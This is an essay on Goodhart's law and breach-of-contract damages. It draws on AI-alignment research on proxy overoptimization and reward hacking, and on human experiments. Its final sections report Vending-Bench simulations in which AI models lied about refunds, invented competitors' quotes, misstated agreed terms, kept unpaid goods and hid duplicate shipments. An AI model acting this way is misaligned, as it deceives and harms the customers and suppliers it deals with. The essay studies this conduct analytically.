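The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

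*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly: it occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between the optimizer's intended goal and the proxy for it to collapse. Breach doesn't quite fit this definition, because a selfish promisor never intended to protect the promisee. Protecting the promisee is the goal of whoever uses damages to influence the promisor.

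### Damages as an incentive

This situation fits a category that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a (possibly untrue) story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In these cases, a regulator adds an incentive to someone's existing goal. The promisor's existing goal is g, his gain from breach, and damages of D reduce it to g − D. If D equalled L, he would be maximizing g − L, the combined gain of both parties.

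Damages are therefore only one cost in his calculation. An agent that only minimized damages would keep every promise, since it owes no damages when it performs.

When damages are too low, the size of the error is easy to state. The promisor's profit from a breach is g − D, and the breach leaves the promisee worse off by the shortfall, u. For the two of them together:

value created = (g − D) − u

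In the wedding example this is $700 − $1,500, or −$800. The equation also holds when there are legal costs, because D includes his and u includes hers.

The promisor's profit thus overstates the value of a breach by u. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score does no harm if it is too high by the same amount for every option, since it still ranks the options correctly. But a shortfall of $1,500 on every contract would do harm, because it would inflate the score for breaching and not for performing. The error would make no difference only if the promisor were choosing which of two contracts to breach. If the wedding and the party both had a shortfall of $1,500, for example, an agent that had to cancel one would cancel the right one.

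### The four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which a measure can fail, and noted that they often occur together.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose real losses from breach are 80 or 120, and courts are equally likely to award 20 too much or 20 too little. The contracts with the lowest damages, 60, all have losses of 80. A promisor who breaks those contracts causes a below-average loss, but it is still a third more than the damages he pays.

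This is close to the selection effect in the earlier model of a promisor who predicts awards, but the remedy carries over less well. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional variant may be the easiest to overcome, because an optimizer who knows about the noise can allow for it. A basketball coach would want to correct for the noise, but a promisor who profits from it has no reason to.

The extremal variant occurs when optimization pushes a measure outside the range in which it was reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The cost of suing has a similar effect on damages. For large claims, a bigger loss usually means a higher price of breach. For claims too small to justify a lawyer, D is close to zero whether the couple would lose $200 or $2,000, and a promisor looking for cheap breaches will find many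 among these claims. The contracts involved are not extreme in the ordinary sense, though, because a great many consumer purchases are this small.

In the causal variant, the optimizer intends the goal but acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades doesn't improve anyone's learning. This variant fits a considerate photographer better than a selfish one, because the considerate one intends the goal. Suppose he tells his agent to keep damages low because he doesn't want to hurt his customers. If the agent adds a clause limiting his liability to $100, expected damages fall but the customers are no safer.

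The adversarial variant, which includes the cobra effect, involves a second party with different aims. It best fits a promisor who cares only about profit. He may choose among contracts as he finds them, or change something the regulator treated as fixed, such as whether customers can afford to sue. He can do either without being hostile to the law, like Holmes's bad man, who only wants to know what a breach will cost him.

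Experiments on the other variants of Goodhart's law may not predict what happens in the adversarial one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out the adversarial variant because the language models of the time were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately. It advised caution about extrapolating its results to stronger models.

### When a proxy leaves something out

Besides containing random errors, damages omit whole kinds of value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what can happen when an objective leaves out things a person values. In the model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are limited. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of those features and improves it as far as it can. The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising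 revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in its objective. As the system pursues that objective, total value rises at first and then falls below its starting point.

They proved that if the process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level, because above that level the robot could still give up some of the feature for a little more of something its objective counts. They noted that this isn't necessarily bad. If the Peevyhouses had valued their restored land at only $300, leaving it unrestored would have been sensible.

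Their main result is more alarming. In worlds where pushing any feature too far is either impossible or not worth what must be given up for it, the robot will eventually reduce the person's total value below any level, however low, provided that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

Much of this applies to breach. The couple value the photographer's style, a court would ignore it, and his Saturday is a scarce resource that the agent can sell to someone else. The model also applies to how well an agent performs. Suppose the couple want pictures that take 20 hours to edit, but a court would award nothing as long as the pictures were usable. An agent that weighed only damages against the photographer's time would cut the editing to the minimum needed to make the pictures usable.

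But the couple's possible loss is limited and not especially large. At worst, nonperformance leaves them without pictures, which they value at $3,000, and hiring a substitute reduces the loss to $2,000. The promisor also has to pay for part of the loss, whereas the robot incurs no penalty for reducing a feature that its objective omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main result also depends on the objective staying fixed. They showed that a person who keeps revising the objective can keep benefiting if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. Courts do revise the rules on damages, but according to Goldberg, *Hadley*'s requirement of tacit acceptance lasted almost a century.

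### A limit on the harm from one breach

A promisor who breaches only when g exceeds D always makes a profit. Any loss to the two parties together must therefore be smaller than the promisee's own loss. Leaving legal costs aside:

value destroyed = L − g < L − D = u

Counting legal costs doesn't change the limit. The value destroyed then includes what both sides spend on lawyers, but the promisor still has a net gain, so the total is less than u.

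For the couple, u is $1,500. If the rival client offers $3,501, g is $501 and the breach destroys $1,499. The photographer gains only $1, so the limit does not keep the waste in proportion to his gain.

Small shortfalls also lead to fewer wasteful breaches, because fewer gains fall between D and L. In the earlier model, where the waste rose with the square of the error, a shortfall of 40 wasted 4 per contract, so a shortfall of 4 would waste 0.04. A small, fixed gap therefore can't cause unlimited loss from one breach, and the average loss per contract is very small.

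The limit depends on the promisor forecasting D correctly. If the agent wrongly believed that the couple would never claim their $500, it might accept $3,300 and destroy $1,700 of value. The limit also doesn't cover harm to people outside the contract, such as customers who go without the baker's bread. And it can be high relative to the contract price. Even if the baker had hired a mixer, the late gear would have left her with a shortfall of $25,000 on a $400 part.

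### Harmless, mild and severe cases

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) helps explain why it matters so much that the shortfall be limited. The paper treats a measure as the goal plus an error and examines the highest-scoring options. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if the error has a heavier tail than the goal, meaning enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, higher scores among the top options can go with worse outcomes.

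Majka and El-Mhamdi extended this work to errors that depend on the goal, and defined four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the goal still reaches its maximum, but the measure stops being informative along the way. In the weak case, the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. In their example of the strong case, the error has no upper limit and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest.

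The promisor's calculation has the same form, since his profit equals the value created plus the shortfall, u. If u can never exceed $1,500, a breach that earns him $10,000 must create at least $8,500 of value. His most profitable breaches are therefore efficient, and the strong case can't arise unless shortfalls grow with profits. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. But for a single breach with a known shortfall, the harmful range is profits between zero and u.

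Unfortunately, a promisor carries out every breach that pays, including those that pay less than u. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward, and the result can meet that definition. In the earlier model, learning to predict the courts' errors raised the promisor's earnings from 25 to 29 and lowered the total from 25 to 21. This is a mild case, because 21 is still better than the zero from performing every contract.

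The effect of selecting outputs by a flawed measure also depends on which outputs it overrates. Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs. When the measure overrated rare outputs, choosing the highest-scoring of several samples first raised true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68, and heavier selection then lowered it towards 0.10. When the measure overrated the most common output, quality fell from the start. Damages look more like the second case, since an agent can find shortfalls in ordinary bookings and purchases without searching for anything unusual.

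A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour improves it while making the true outcome worse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues on when this is possible. Given a rich enough set of behaviours, every proxy is hackable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the goal, but for a finite set some imperfect proxies are safe. Damages are similar. If the photographer could only receive offers of $3,200 or $6,000, damages of $500 would lead him to the right decision either way, even though they are $1,500 too low. The error does harm only if he can receive offers between $3,500 and $5,000.

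*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) has the most pessimistic result. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based only on outcomes does far worse than an agent acting at random. In the paper's example, an agent managing an electricity grid reduces the number of outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which risks a catastrophic blackout. A designer could forbid that, but there are too many other possibilities to list and forbid them all.

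Marklund and colleagues assume in their main theorem that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, though a second version relaxes this for groups of similar outcomes. Damages provide more information than this assumption allows, because a rule that charges more for larger provable losses covers countless breaches without listing them. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most known examples of AI systems exploiting their objectives are benign, and they prove that an imperfect objective can be useful to an agent with limited capabilities, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The promisor in the earlier model likewise created more value when he knew only the average award than when he could predict the errors.

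### More breaches and larger shortfalls

Even if the loss from each breach is limited, the total can be large. A firm with 10,000 contracts and a shortfall of $50 on each could destroy almost $500,000. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes small rewards adding up in a similar way. In its example, an agent can wait at a stepping stone or go on to a valuable goal, after which it earns little for a long time. If its objective attaches even a small reward to the stepping stone, the agent stays there, because a small reward in every period adds up to more than an occasional large one.

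An agent can also look for more opportunities to break each promise. Suppose each potential client has a 10% chance of offering between $3,500 and $5,000 for the couple's Saturday, with every amount in that range equally likely, and otherwise offers too little to make the agent breach. If the agent asks one client, it breaches 10% of the time and destroys $75 of value per booking on average. If it asks 20 clients and accepts the best offer, it breaches 88% of the time and destroys about $454. But if it asks 100 clients, it destroys only about $148, because the best offer is usually close to $5,000.

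Looking for higher offers therefore becomes less harmful if it goes far enough, since the money reflects real value to someone. But once D is below L, reducing D further only adds breaches that destroy value.

Wahi proves that giving an optimizer more options can raise the largest possible gap between the proxy and the goal, but never lower it. A promisor who drafts the terms, chooses his counterparties and decides when to breach can make the shortfalls in damages larger, while one who takes contracts as they come can only exploit the shortfalls he finds.

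Terms that make claims expensive to bring lower D without changing L, and so does choosing counterparties who are unlikely to sue. Timing can increase L instead, because a promisee who learns of the breach late has fewer alternatives. If the photographer drops out on the morning of the wedding and nobody can replace him, the couple lose $3,000. Assume that a court would still award them the $500 difference in market price:

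| | Real loss | Damages paid | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cancellation | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Early, and the couple don't claim | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Too late for a substitute | $3,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Too late, and they don't claim | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

The photographer gains from lower damages, not from a larger loss to the couple, so he has no reason to delay just to hurt them. But waiting lets his agent see more offers, and an agent that counts only D ignores the harm the delay does to the couple. The foreseeability rule adds to the problem because courts judge foreseeability as of the date of the contract, while the promisee's stakes may keep growing after it.

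Even an agent that controls all of this can't push the shortfall above the promisee's entire loss plus her legal costs, because damages can't fall below zero.

### When the description is accurate

Damages that are too low don't by themselves amount to a Goodhart effect. If courts awarded exactly 20 too little in every case, promisors would breach too often, but damages would still rise and fall with losses, so the relationship between the two would not have collapsed. There is also no relationship to collapse if damages never reflected some kind of value, such as the couple's fondness for their photographer's style.

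Goodhart's law applies when damages track losses fairly well across contracts in general, but the errors vary and the promisor can predict or influence them. His gains from breach must also fall between the damages and the real loss often enough for the errors to change what he does. If he never receives a tempting offer, he will keep his promises however badly courts measure the loss.

These conditions suggest comparing damages with losses in both broken and unbroken contracts. In the earlier model, damages matched losses on average across all contracts but were 16% too low in the contracts that the promisor chose to break. A gap like that would be evidence of a Goodhart effect if it appeared after firms began to use agents to forecast awards. If damages were equally inadequate in both groups, the more likely explanation would be that courts award too little. The comparison would miss a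 clause that a firm had added to all its contracts, since the clause would lower damages in both groups. A researcher would have to compare the firm's contracts from before and after the change to detect its effect.

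## Do people and firms breach when damages are too low?

Damages have fallen short of real losses since at least *Hadley* in 1854, and people have kept making contracts. Ordinary promisors rarely abandon their deals, as Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell (2023) note in *Expecting Specific Performance*, even though damages often leave out part of the loss and most small contracts are not worth suing over.

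Court records don't include breaches where the promisee couldn't afford to sue, so a small number of lawsuits doesn't prove that people keep their promises. Better evidence comes from asking businesses what they do and from experiments in which people can profit by breaching.

### Businesses that seldom sue

*Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963), the best-known study of how firms use contracts, reported interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. None of the 12 purchasing agents or ten sales managers Macaulay asked had ever been through a contract trial. One commercial law firm with over 40 lawyers handled only about six such trials a year.

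Many firms didn't make sure that a court would enforce their agreements. Seven interviewees said their companies regularly used requirements contracts, in which a supplier agrees to provide whatever quantity the buyer needs. Wisconsin courts probably would not have enforced these contracts at the time. Three of the seven were company lawyers who knew this, and none of the seven thought the enforcement problem made any difference. If a court won't enforce a contract, damages, D, are zero, and Holmes's bad man would break the contract for any gain.

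But these firms did not always perform. By law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. One lawyer's clients objected when he called a cancelled order a breach of contract, because they didn't think of cancelling as wrong.

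So these businesses did break contracts, and they paid less than the formula requires. Macaulay did not measure whether the cancellations destroyed value. A seller who lets a good customer cancel may get the money back through later orders, and his loss would then be smaller than the damages he didn't collect.

Macaulay attributed the general reliability of business to what he called non-legal sanctions. Salesmen had to face angry customers themselves, so they put pressure on the production staff. Some buyers issued "report cards" on their suppliers, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad ones. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, and suing would have damaged these relationships. Macaulay also thought a firm that sued and won might get vindication "but not much money".

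His sample was narrow, with seventeen companies that made machinery and none that made food or textiles. He called the findings preliminary. He found that the restraints weaken when a relationship ends. The most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts was probably a dealer's claim that a manufacturer had wrongly terminated his franchise, and such a dealer had no future business with the manufacturer to protect.

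### A cost besides damages

Later research found more organized sanctions in some trades. Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues cite Barak Richman's description of the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose members punish bad behaviour collectively, and Lisa Bernstein's study of the cotton industry, where merchants combine private arbitration with the threat of harm to a trader's reputation. Ben-Shahar and Bernstein pointed out that a promisee can complain about a breach without revealing how much she lost, which gives reputational sanctions an advantage over damages for a firm with secrets.

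Let n stand for everything that breaching costs the promisor apart from D, whether lost customers or a bad conscience, expressed in money. He then breaches if

g > D + n

In the wedding example, g is $1,200 and D is $500, so any n above $700 stops the photographer from taking the $4,200 booking. If n is $1,500, equal to the couple's shortfall, he behaves as if damages were accurate. A larger n makes him keep the contract too often. If n is $3,000, he would refuse every offer below $6,500, although breach creates value for any offer above $5,000.

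Nothing guarantees that n will match the shortfall. The harm to reputation depends on who hears about the breach, and the loss of future dealings depends on how much the promisee buys, while the shortfall depends on what a court leaves out of damages. Suppose the baker spends $10,000 a year with the supplier who made $4,800 by selling her gear to someone else, and his margin is 20%. If she takes her business elsewhere, he loses $2,000 a year, so before the end of the third year the breach has cost him more than he made from it. The couple were unlikely to need a wedding photographer again, so their photographer had little future business with them to lose.

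### Breach for gain and breach to avoid a loss

People usually regard a deliberate breach as a moral wrong, and motive affects how they judge it. In one web questionnaire in *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron, 2009), subjects punished a contractor more severely when he broke his contract to make more money than when he did so to avoid losing money. In another, subjects rated a deliberate breach about 5 on a seven-point scale of immorality and an act of carelessness that caused the same loss 3.3. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2010), in *Breach Is For Suckers*, suggest that people see breach as a form of exploitation, which would explain why a promisee can feel cheated even if she loses no money.

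A rule on opportunistic breach partly reflects these intuitions. The American Law Institute introduced it in 2011, in section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment (reproduced in Parisi, Porat and Bix, *Opportunistic Breach of Contract*, 2024). The rule applies when the breach is deliberate, the promisor ends up better off than if he had performed, even after paying damages, and damages protect the promisee inadequately, ordinarily because they won't buy her a full equivalent. She may then claim the promisor's profit from the breach instead of damages, a remedy called disgorgement. The photographer's breach appears to meet all three conditions.

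Parisi and colleagues use "opportunistic" more simply, for a breach made to obtain a gain rather than to avoid a loss. Section 39 also counts as profit the money saved by not performing, so it may cover some breaches of both kinds. Klass's seller, for instance, breaches for gain when a third party offers him $13 a unit, and to avoid a loss when his own costs rise to $13. In the standard economic theory, both breaches are efficient and there is no reason to treat them differently.

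A breach can therefore be inefficient without being opportunistic. Suppose a flood ruins the photographer's equipment, and hiring replacements for the wedding would cost him $4,200. He would lose $1,200 by keeping the $3,000 booking, so g is $1,200, the same as when the rival client appeared. Cancelling also destroys the same $800 of value. Most people would probably forgive him more readily for cancelling because of a flood than for taking a better offer, although the couple lose just as much.

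In a 2017 laboratory experiment, Bigoni, Bortolotti, Parisi and Porat tested whether people with money at stake care if a promisor wants to get out of a contract to avoid a loss or to pursue a gain. As Parisi and colleagues describe it, the promisor had to persuade the promisee to cancel the contract, and could not simply breach and pay. Buyers and sellers each had either a loss to avoid or a gain to pursue. Cancelling always created the same surplus, and negotiating cost nothing. Promisees were nevertheless more willing to negotiate with someone who wanted to avoid a loss. When they agreed to let a promisor pursue a gain, they took a larger share of the surplus. Some pairs never agreed, and so gave up money they could have divided.

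Parisi and colleagues infer from this that low damages aren't the only reason people dislike breach. If they were, the promisor's motive shouldn't matter. The experiment doesn't show how often promisors breach when damages are too low, because no promisor in it could breach without consent. But anger affects what some promisees do outside the laboratory. Macaulay mentions executives who sued "to get even" when the likely costs exceeded the likely gains. Promisees like these raise the expected cost of breach for a promisor who can't tell in advance who they are.

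### How much it takes to make people breach

In *Demand for Breach*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) measured what people do when breaking a promise earns them money and leaves someone else worse off. She recruited 90 people, mostly students at the University of Pennsylvania, and paired them anonymously by computer.

In each pair, the sender had $6 and could give the receiver $4, which tripled to $12. Before the sender decided, the receiver said whether he would give back $6. The receiver learned of a second task only after the sender had handed over the money. The task was to count the vowels in a short sentence, and it paid up to $30 but cost $10 to enter. A receiver who entered could give back only $2, so the sender got $4 less than promised. Forty-three receivers had promised the $6 and faced this choice. Each stated in advance which payouts would be enough for him to enter.

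| Profit from breaking the promise | Receivers willing to break it, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| $5 | 8 (19%) |
| $7 | 13 (30%) |
| $10 | 18 (42%) |
| $12 | 22 (51%) |
| $18 | 28 (65%) |
| $24 | 31 (72%) |

The other 12 kept their word at every payout, even though nobody would have known who had broken it. They faced no court, no loss of reputation and no future dealings with the same person, so n consisted almost entirely of conscience. When Wilkinson-Ryan asked afterwards why breaking the deal might be immoral, the reason receivers agreed with most strongly was that it meant going back on their word.

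The smallest profit on offer for breach was $5, more than the $4 that the sender lost, so every breach in the game was efficient and the receivers who refused gave up combined gains. By the economic test, conscience was too strong in most of them. The game didn't offer profits below $4, where breach would have destroyed value. Fewer people broke their promises as the profit fell, so presumably no more than a fifth would have done so for $3. That fifth may matter most here, because all of them had planned to break the promise from the start.

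To test larger stakes, Wilkinson-Ryan also gave 200 people hypothetical car sales. In one, a buyer had agreed to pay a dealer $10,000 and then found the same car for less elsewhere. Some participants read that backing out would cost $500, and others that the law let them cancel for free within a day, but the net savings were the same. In a second scenario, participants were sellers who had received a better offer. Across all four versions, 21% to 29% would back out to gain $100. At the largest profit, $2,000 for the buyer and $1,400 for the seller, 18% to 37% still refused to back out, including some who had read that the law let them cancel for free.

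An earlier study of hers gives a rough idea of the size of n. Participants would have profited from any competing offer above $2,000, but they said they wanted $3,000 to $4,000 before they would breach. They may have overstated their reluctance, because the questions were hypothetical and refusing an offer lost them no real money.

### When a penalty becomes a price

People may feel less guilty about doing wrong once it has a price. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a fine for lateness. They thought that parents had previously believed lateness might have some unspecified and possibly serious consequence, but then took the fine to be the worst that could happen.

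That explanation concerns information as much as morality. Samuel Bowles describes an experiment that fits the moral explanation better. Subjects at first took much less from a common resource than would have maximized their own earnings. A fine for taking too much nearly eliminated this restraint, and was too small to produce the best outcome for the group. A fine or a damages award raises D but may reduce n by more.

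In Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron's remaining questionnaire, subjects set lower damages when the promisor asked to negotiate the sum before breaching than when he had already breached. A liquidated damages clause also settles the sum in advance, by fixing in the contract what a party will owe for breaching. Depoorter and Tontrup's *How Law Frames Moral Intuitions* (2012) found that people's moral judgments of breach depended strongly on whether the default rule let the promisee insist on performance.

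Most people don't know what a breach would cost them. Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues asked 150 people about a seller who backs out of an agreement to sell his used car for $15,000, when a similar car would cost the buyer $17,000. American courts would normally award the buyer the $2,000 difference, but about 75% of respondents wrote that the judge would, or should, make him sell the car, and only about 10% mentioned damages.

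This belief discourages breach. In another experiment by Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues, 401 people imagined agreeing to sell a car for $11,500 and then getting an $18,000 offer from a neighbour. They also imagined a restaurant owner who could cancel a $3,000 booking for one worth $10,000. Some participants were told that a lawyer friend had explained that a court might order either performance or damages, which were $1,500 for the car. In both scenarios, they were significantly more willing to breach than participants who heard nothing about specific remedies. Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues suspect that the explanation both lowered the expected cost of breach and made breach feel less wrong, but they don't know how much each contributed.

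This ignorance is easy to dispel. When Matthew Seligman asked people to choose between damages and an order to perform in a dispute over an unbuilt deck, only 23% predicted the order. Research on noncompete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival firm, suggests that correcting such beliefs can change decisions. J.J. Prescott and Evan Starr told some employees whether their states enforced these clauses. Among employees who weren't told, 51% said their clause would be a factor in declining a competitor's offer, compared with 26% of those who were.

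### Which restraints would hold an agent?

None of these studies involved software agents, so the judgments that follow are inferences from research on people.

Ignorance of the law would probably disappear first, because an agent can easily look up the remedy for breach. The agent could also weaken the restraint on its principal (the person or firm it acts for) by telling him what the remedy is. If the photographer makes the final decision himself but his agent tells him that a court would award only $500, the agent is doing what the lawyer friend did in the experiment, so this inference goes only slightly beyond the evidence.

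The effort of calculating the gain from a breach would not remain a restraint for much longer. Macaulay describes clerks who checked 100 to 500 order forms a day and had no time to read the terms on the back. His study doesn't show how many breaches this prevented, so the importance of effort as a restraint is partly an inference. Effort would matter most for small contracts, where a lawyer's advice costs more than the possible gain.

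The effect of conscience is harder to predict. Experiments would be needed to show whether language models are reluctant to break promises, and whether a stated price reduces that reluctance as it may in people. The principal's own conscience may have little effect, because a photographer who only told his agent to maximize income might never hear about the couple. In Wilkinson-Ryan's game, by contrast, every receiver made the choice personally, and one who held out for a large payout wrote of having thought about "the other person in the room". The couple might also be less indignant about a breach by an agent. Uriel Haran found that people tend to see breach by an organization as a legitimate business decision and breach by an individual as a moral transgression, but it is uncertain whether they would see an agent's breach as they see an organization's.

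Damage to reputation and lost future business are the deterrents most likely to still work on an AI agent, because they cost the principal money and even a purely selfish agent has reason to count them. But the agent would have to look far enough ahead. An agent that maximized the supplier's income for the current quarter would sell the baker's gear to someone else, while one that considered the next three years would deliver it. Some of the sanctions Macaulay described would also stop working, because an agent doesn't fear a customer's anger or meet customers socially.

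These commercial restraints are weakest when a customer buys only once and few others will hear their complaints. Many of these purchases are also too small to sue over. A similar problem arises when a customer needs the other party to perform at the end of their relationship. American courts have developed special rules for one such case, in which an insurer withholds payment.

Suppose the photographer expects to lose $300 in future bookings if he cancels on the couple, and would need another $600 to make up for feeling bad about it. His n is $900, which is more than the $700 he would keep after paying damages, so he photographs the wedding. An agent that counted only the $300 would cancel, because $300 is less than $700.

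## What do AI systems do when breach pays?

Some language models recommend nearly every profitable breach, and others recommend almost none. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five leading models the standard question about efficient breach, which is whether a promisor should break a contract when he finds a more profitable opportunity and expectation damages would make the promisee whole. They collected 158,388 answers.

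At baseline, when the instructions did not cast the model as a lawyer, OpenAI's GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 71.3% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Rizner, in a shorter account also titled *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, reports that every model correctly calculated that breach starts to pay at about $2,001. Bad arithmetic therefore doesn't explain the gap. He suggests that the models may have different "normative guardrails", or limits on what they will recommend even when breach is profitable.

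In the notation used earlier for people, the models' answers agreed on D, but their advice fits very different values of n, the cost of breach apart from damages. GPT-5's advice fits an n of zero, while Opus 4.1's fits an n larger than almost any profit on offer.

With so many answers, these percentages are precise for these models and this question. They are a poor guide to later models, since GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025 and all have successors. Rizner also works for Filevine, a legal software company that issued the article as a working paper and has an interest in how lawyers choose AI tools.

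### Priced promises and role prompts

Adding a liquidated damages clause to the contract made models recommend breach more often, by an average of 8.9 percentage points. The increase was 19.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.1 for Opus 4.1. Wilkinson-Ryan had found the same tendency in people, and Rizner thinks that models, like people, treat a stated price as a sign that the parties expected breach and would accept it.

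That is a fair reading if the promisee helped to set the sum with her own loss in mind. Suppose the wedding couple and their photographer had agreed on damages of $2,000, the couple's real loss. An agent willing to breach whenever it was profitable would then cancel only when cancelling created value. But if the photographer's standard terms fixed the sum at $500, the same agent would more often cancel when cancelling destroyed value. Rizner and Krzus's cases can't show whether models would distinguish between these situations, because damages covered the whole loss in every case.

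Telling a model to act as the client's attorney had no consistent effect. It raised the rate for Opus 4.1 by 24.4 points, lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 21 points and left GPT-5 at 100%. Given the baseline figures, Opus 4.1 would then be at about 28% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 50%. So a single line of instructions can change the rate substantially, but a firm couldn't predict the direction without testing its own model.

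Rizner and Krzus conclude that a firm choosing a legal AI system is also choosing a philosophy of contract. Rizner advises lawyers to disclose which models and prompts they use and to check important advice on several systems. He also suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI advice could name a "model of record" when they sign. A promisee who knew that the other side would consult a model like GPT-5 could at least ask for a lower price or a larger payment if that side breaches.

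### From advice to action

Because damages equalled the loss in these cases, GPT-5's answers don't show whether it was comparing the gain from breach (g) with the damages (D) or with the real loss (L). It would tell the photographer to cancel the wedding booking for $4,200 if it compared g with D, but to keep the booking if it compared g with L. Opus 4.1's reluctance to recommend breach would protect the couple, but it would also prevent efficient breaches like the one in Klass's example.

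The models also received one case at a time, with the consequences spelled out. To produce a selection effect, an agent would have to estimate damages itself, compare many contracts and breach the ones that are cheap to breach. Rizner and Krzus didn't test whether models look for cases where damages understate the loss, or whether a model with control of the bookings would do what it advises.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

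The fullest evidence on what models do, rather than what they recommend, comes from a simulated vending business. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year. The model finds wholesalers on the internet, orders stock by email and deals with customers who demand refunds. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or deliver late. The model pays $2 a day for the machine, and its run ends early if it misses more than ten daily payments in a row. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can trade with each other, but each has its own score.

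Under the instructions, the model's primary goal is to maximize profits and its bank balance, and only the balance after a year counts. This is close to telling the photographer's agent to maximize his income. However, the laboratory's description of the simulation includes demanding customers and unreliable suppliers but no court, so D is probably close to zero for most broken promises.

Some of the clearest examples involve refunds. Inc. reports that in tests, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, offered a customer $3.50 and then reconsidered. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* says the model lied to a customer about having processed a refund. Claude World quotes the model's review of its year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had "saved hundreds of dollars". In August, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 across six Arena runs, or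 about $1.42 a run, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The total doesn't show how many customers deserved a refund.

Models also deceived their suppliers. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", though it had also ordered from competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%, and the model placed only one more order. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 claimed in June to have a lower quote from a competing distributor. Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes.

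Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) describes the incidents closest to breach. Each of the three models ran the business alone six times, and then they competed in four Arena games. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol had the highest average final balance, $14,428, but keeping unpaid goods may not be the reason, since negotiation and stocking also affect the score.

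### Which incidents resemble breach?

| Conduct | Models | How the law would probably treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Promising a refund and not paying it | Opus 4.6 | A breach, if the customer was entitled to the money |
| Keeping goods without paying | GPT-6 Sol | A breach, if the model had ordered them |
| Misstating agreed terms | Opus 5.5 | An attempt to escape or rewrite a contract |
| Hiding duplicate shipments | Grok 4.7 | A claim for restitution, since the supplier sent the extra goods by mistake |
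| Inventing rival quotes or exclusive orders | Opus 4.6, Fable 5, Opus 5 | Deception in making a contract, not breach |
| Breaking a truce on prices | Opus 5 | No breach, because courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements |

The broken truces are the weakest evidence, even though they look most like broken promises. Opus 5 broke 11 of them, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Those counts would mean more alongside the number of truces each model had joined. The truces were also agreements between competing sellers to keep prices up. Such agreements harm customers, so a seller that breaks one usually benefits its customers. TechRepublic notes that Opus 5 recognized at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute.

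Misstating agreed terms is more directly relevant to damages, because a supplier who comes to doubt his memory of the price may not claim at all. Opus 5.5 misstated terms to try to get a better deal, not to reduce an award, but the same behaviour would lower D in a real dispute.

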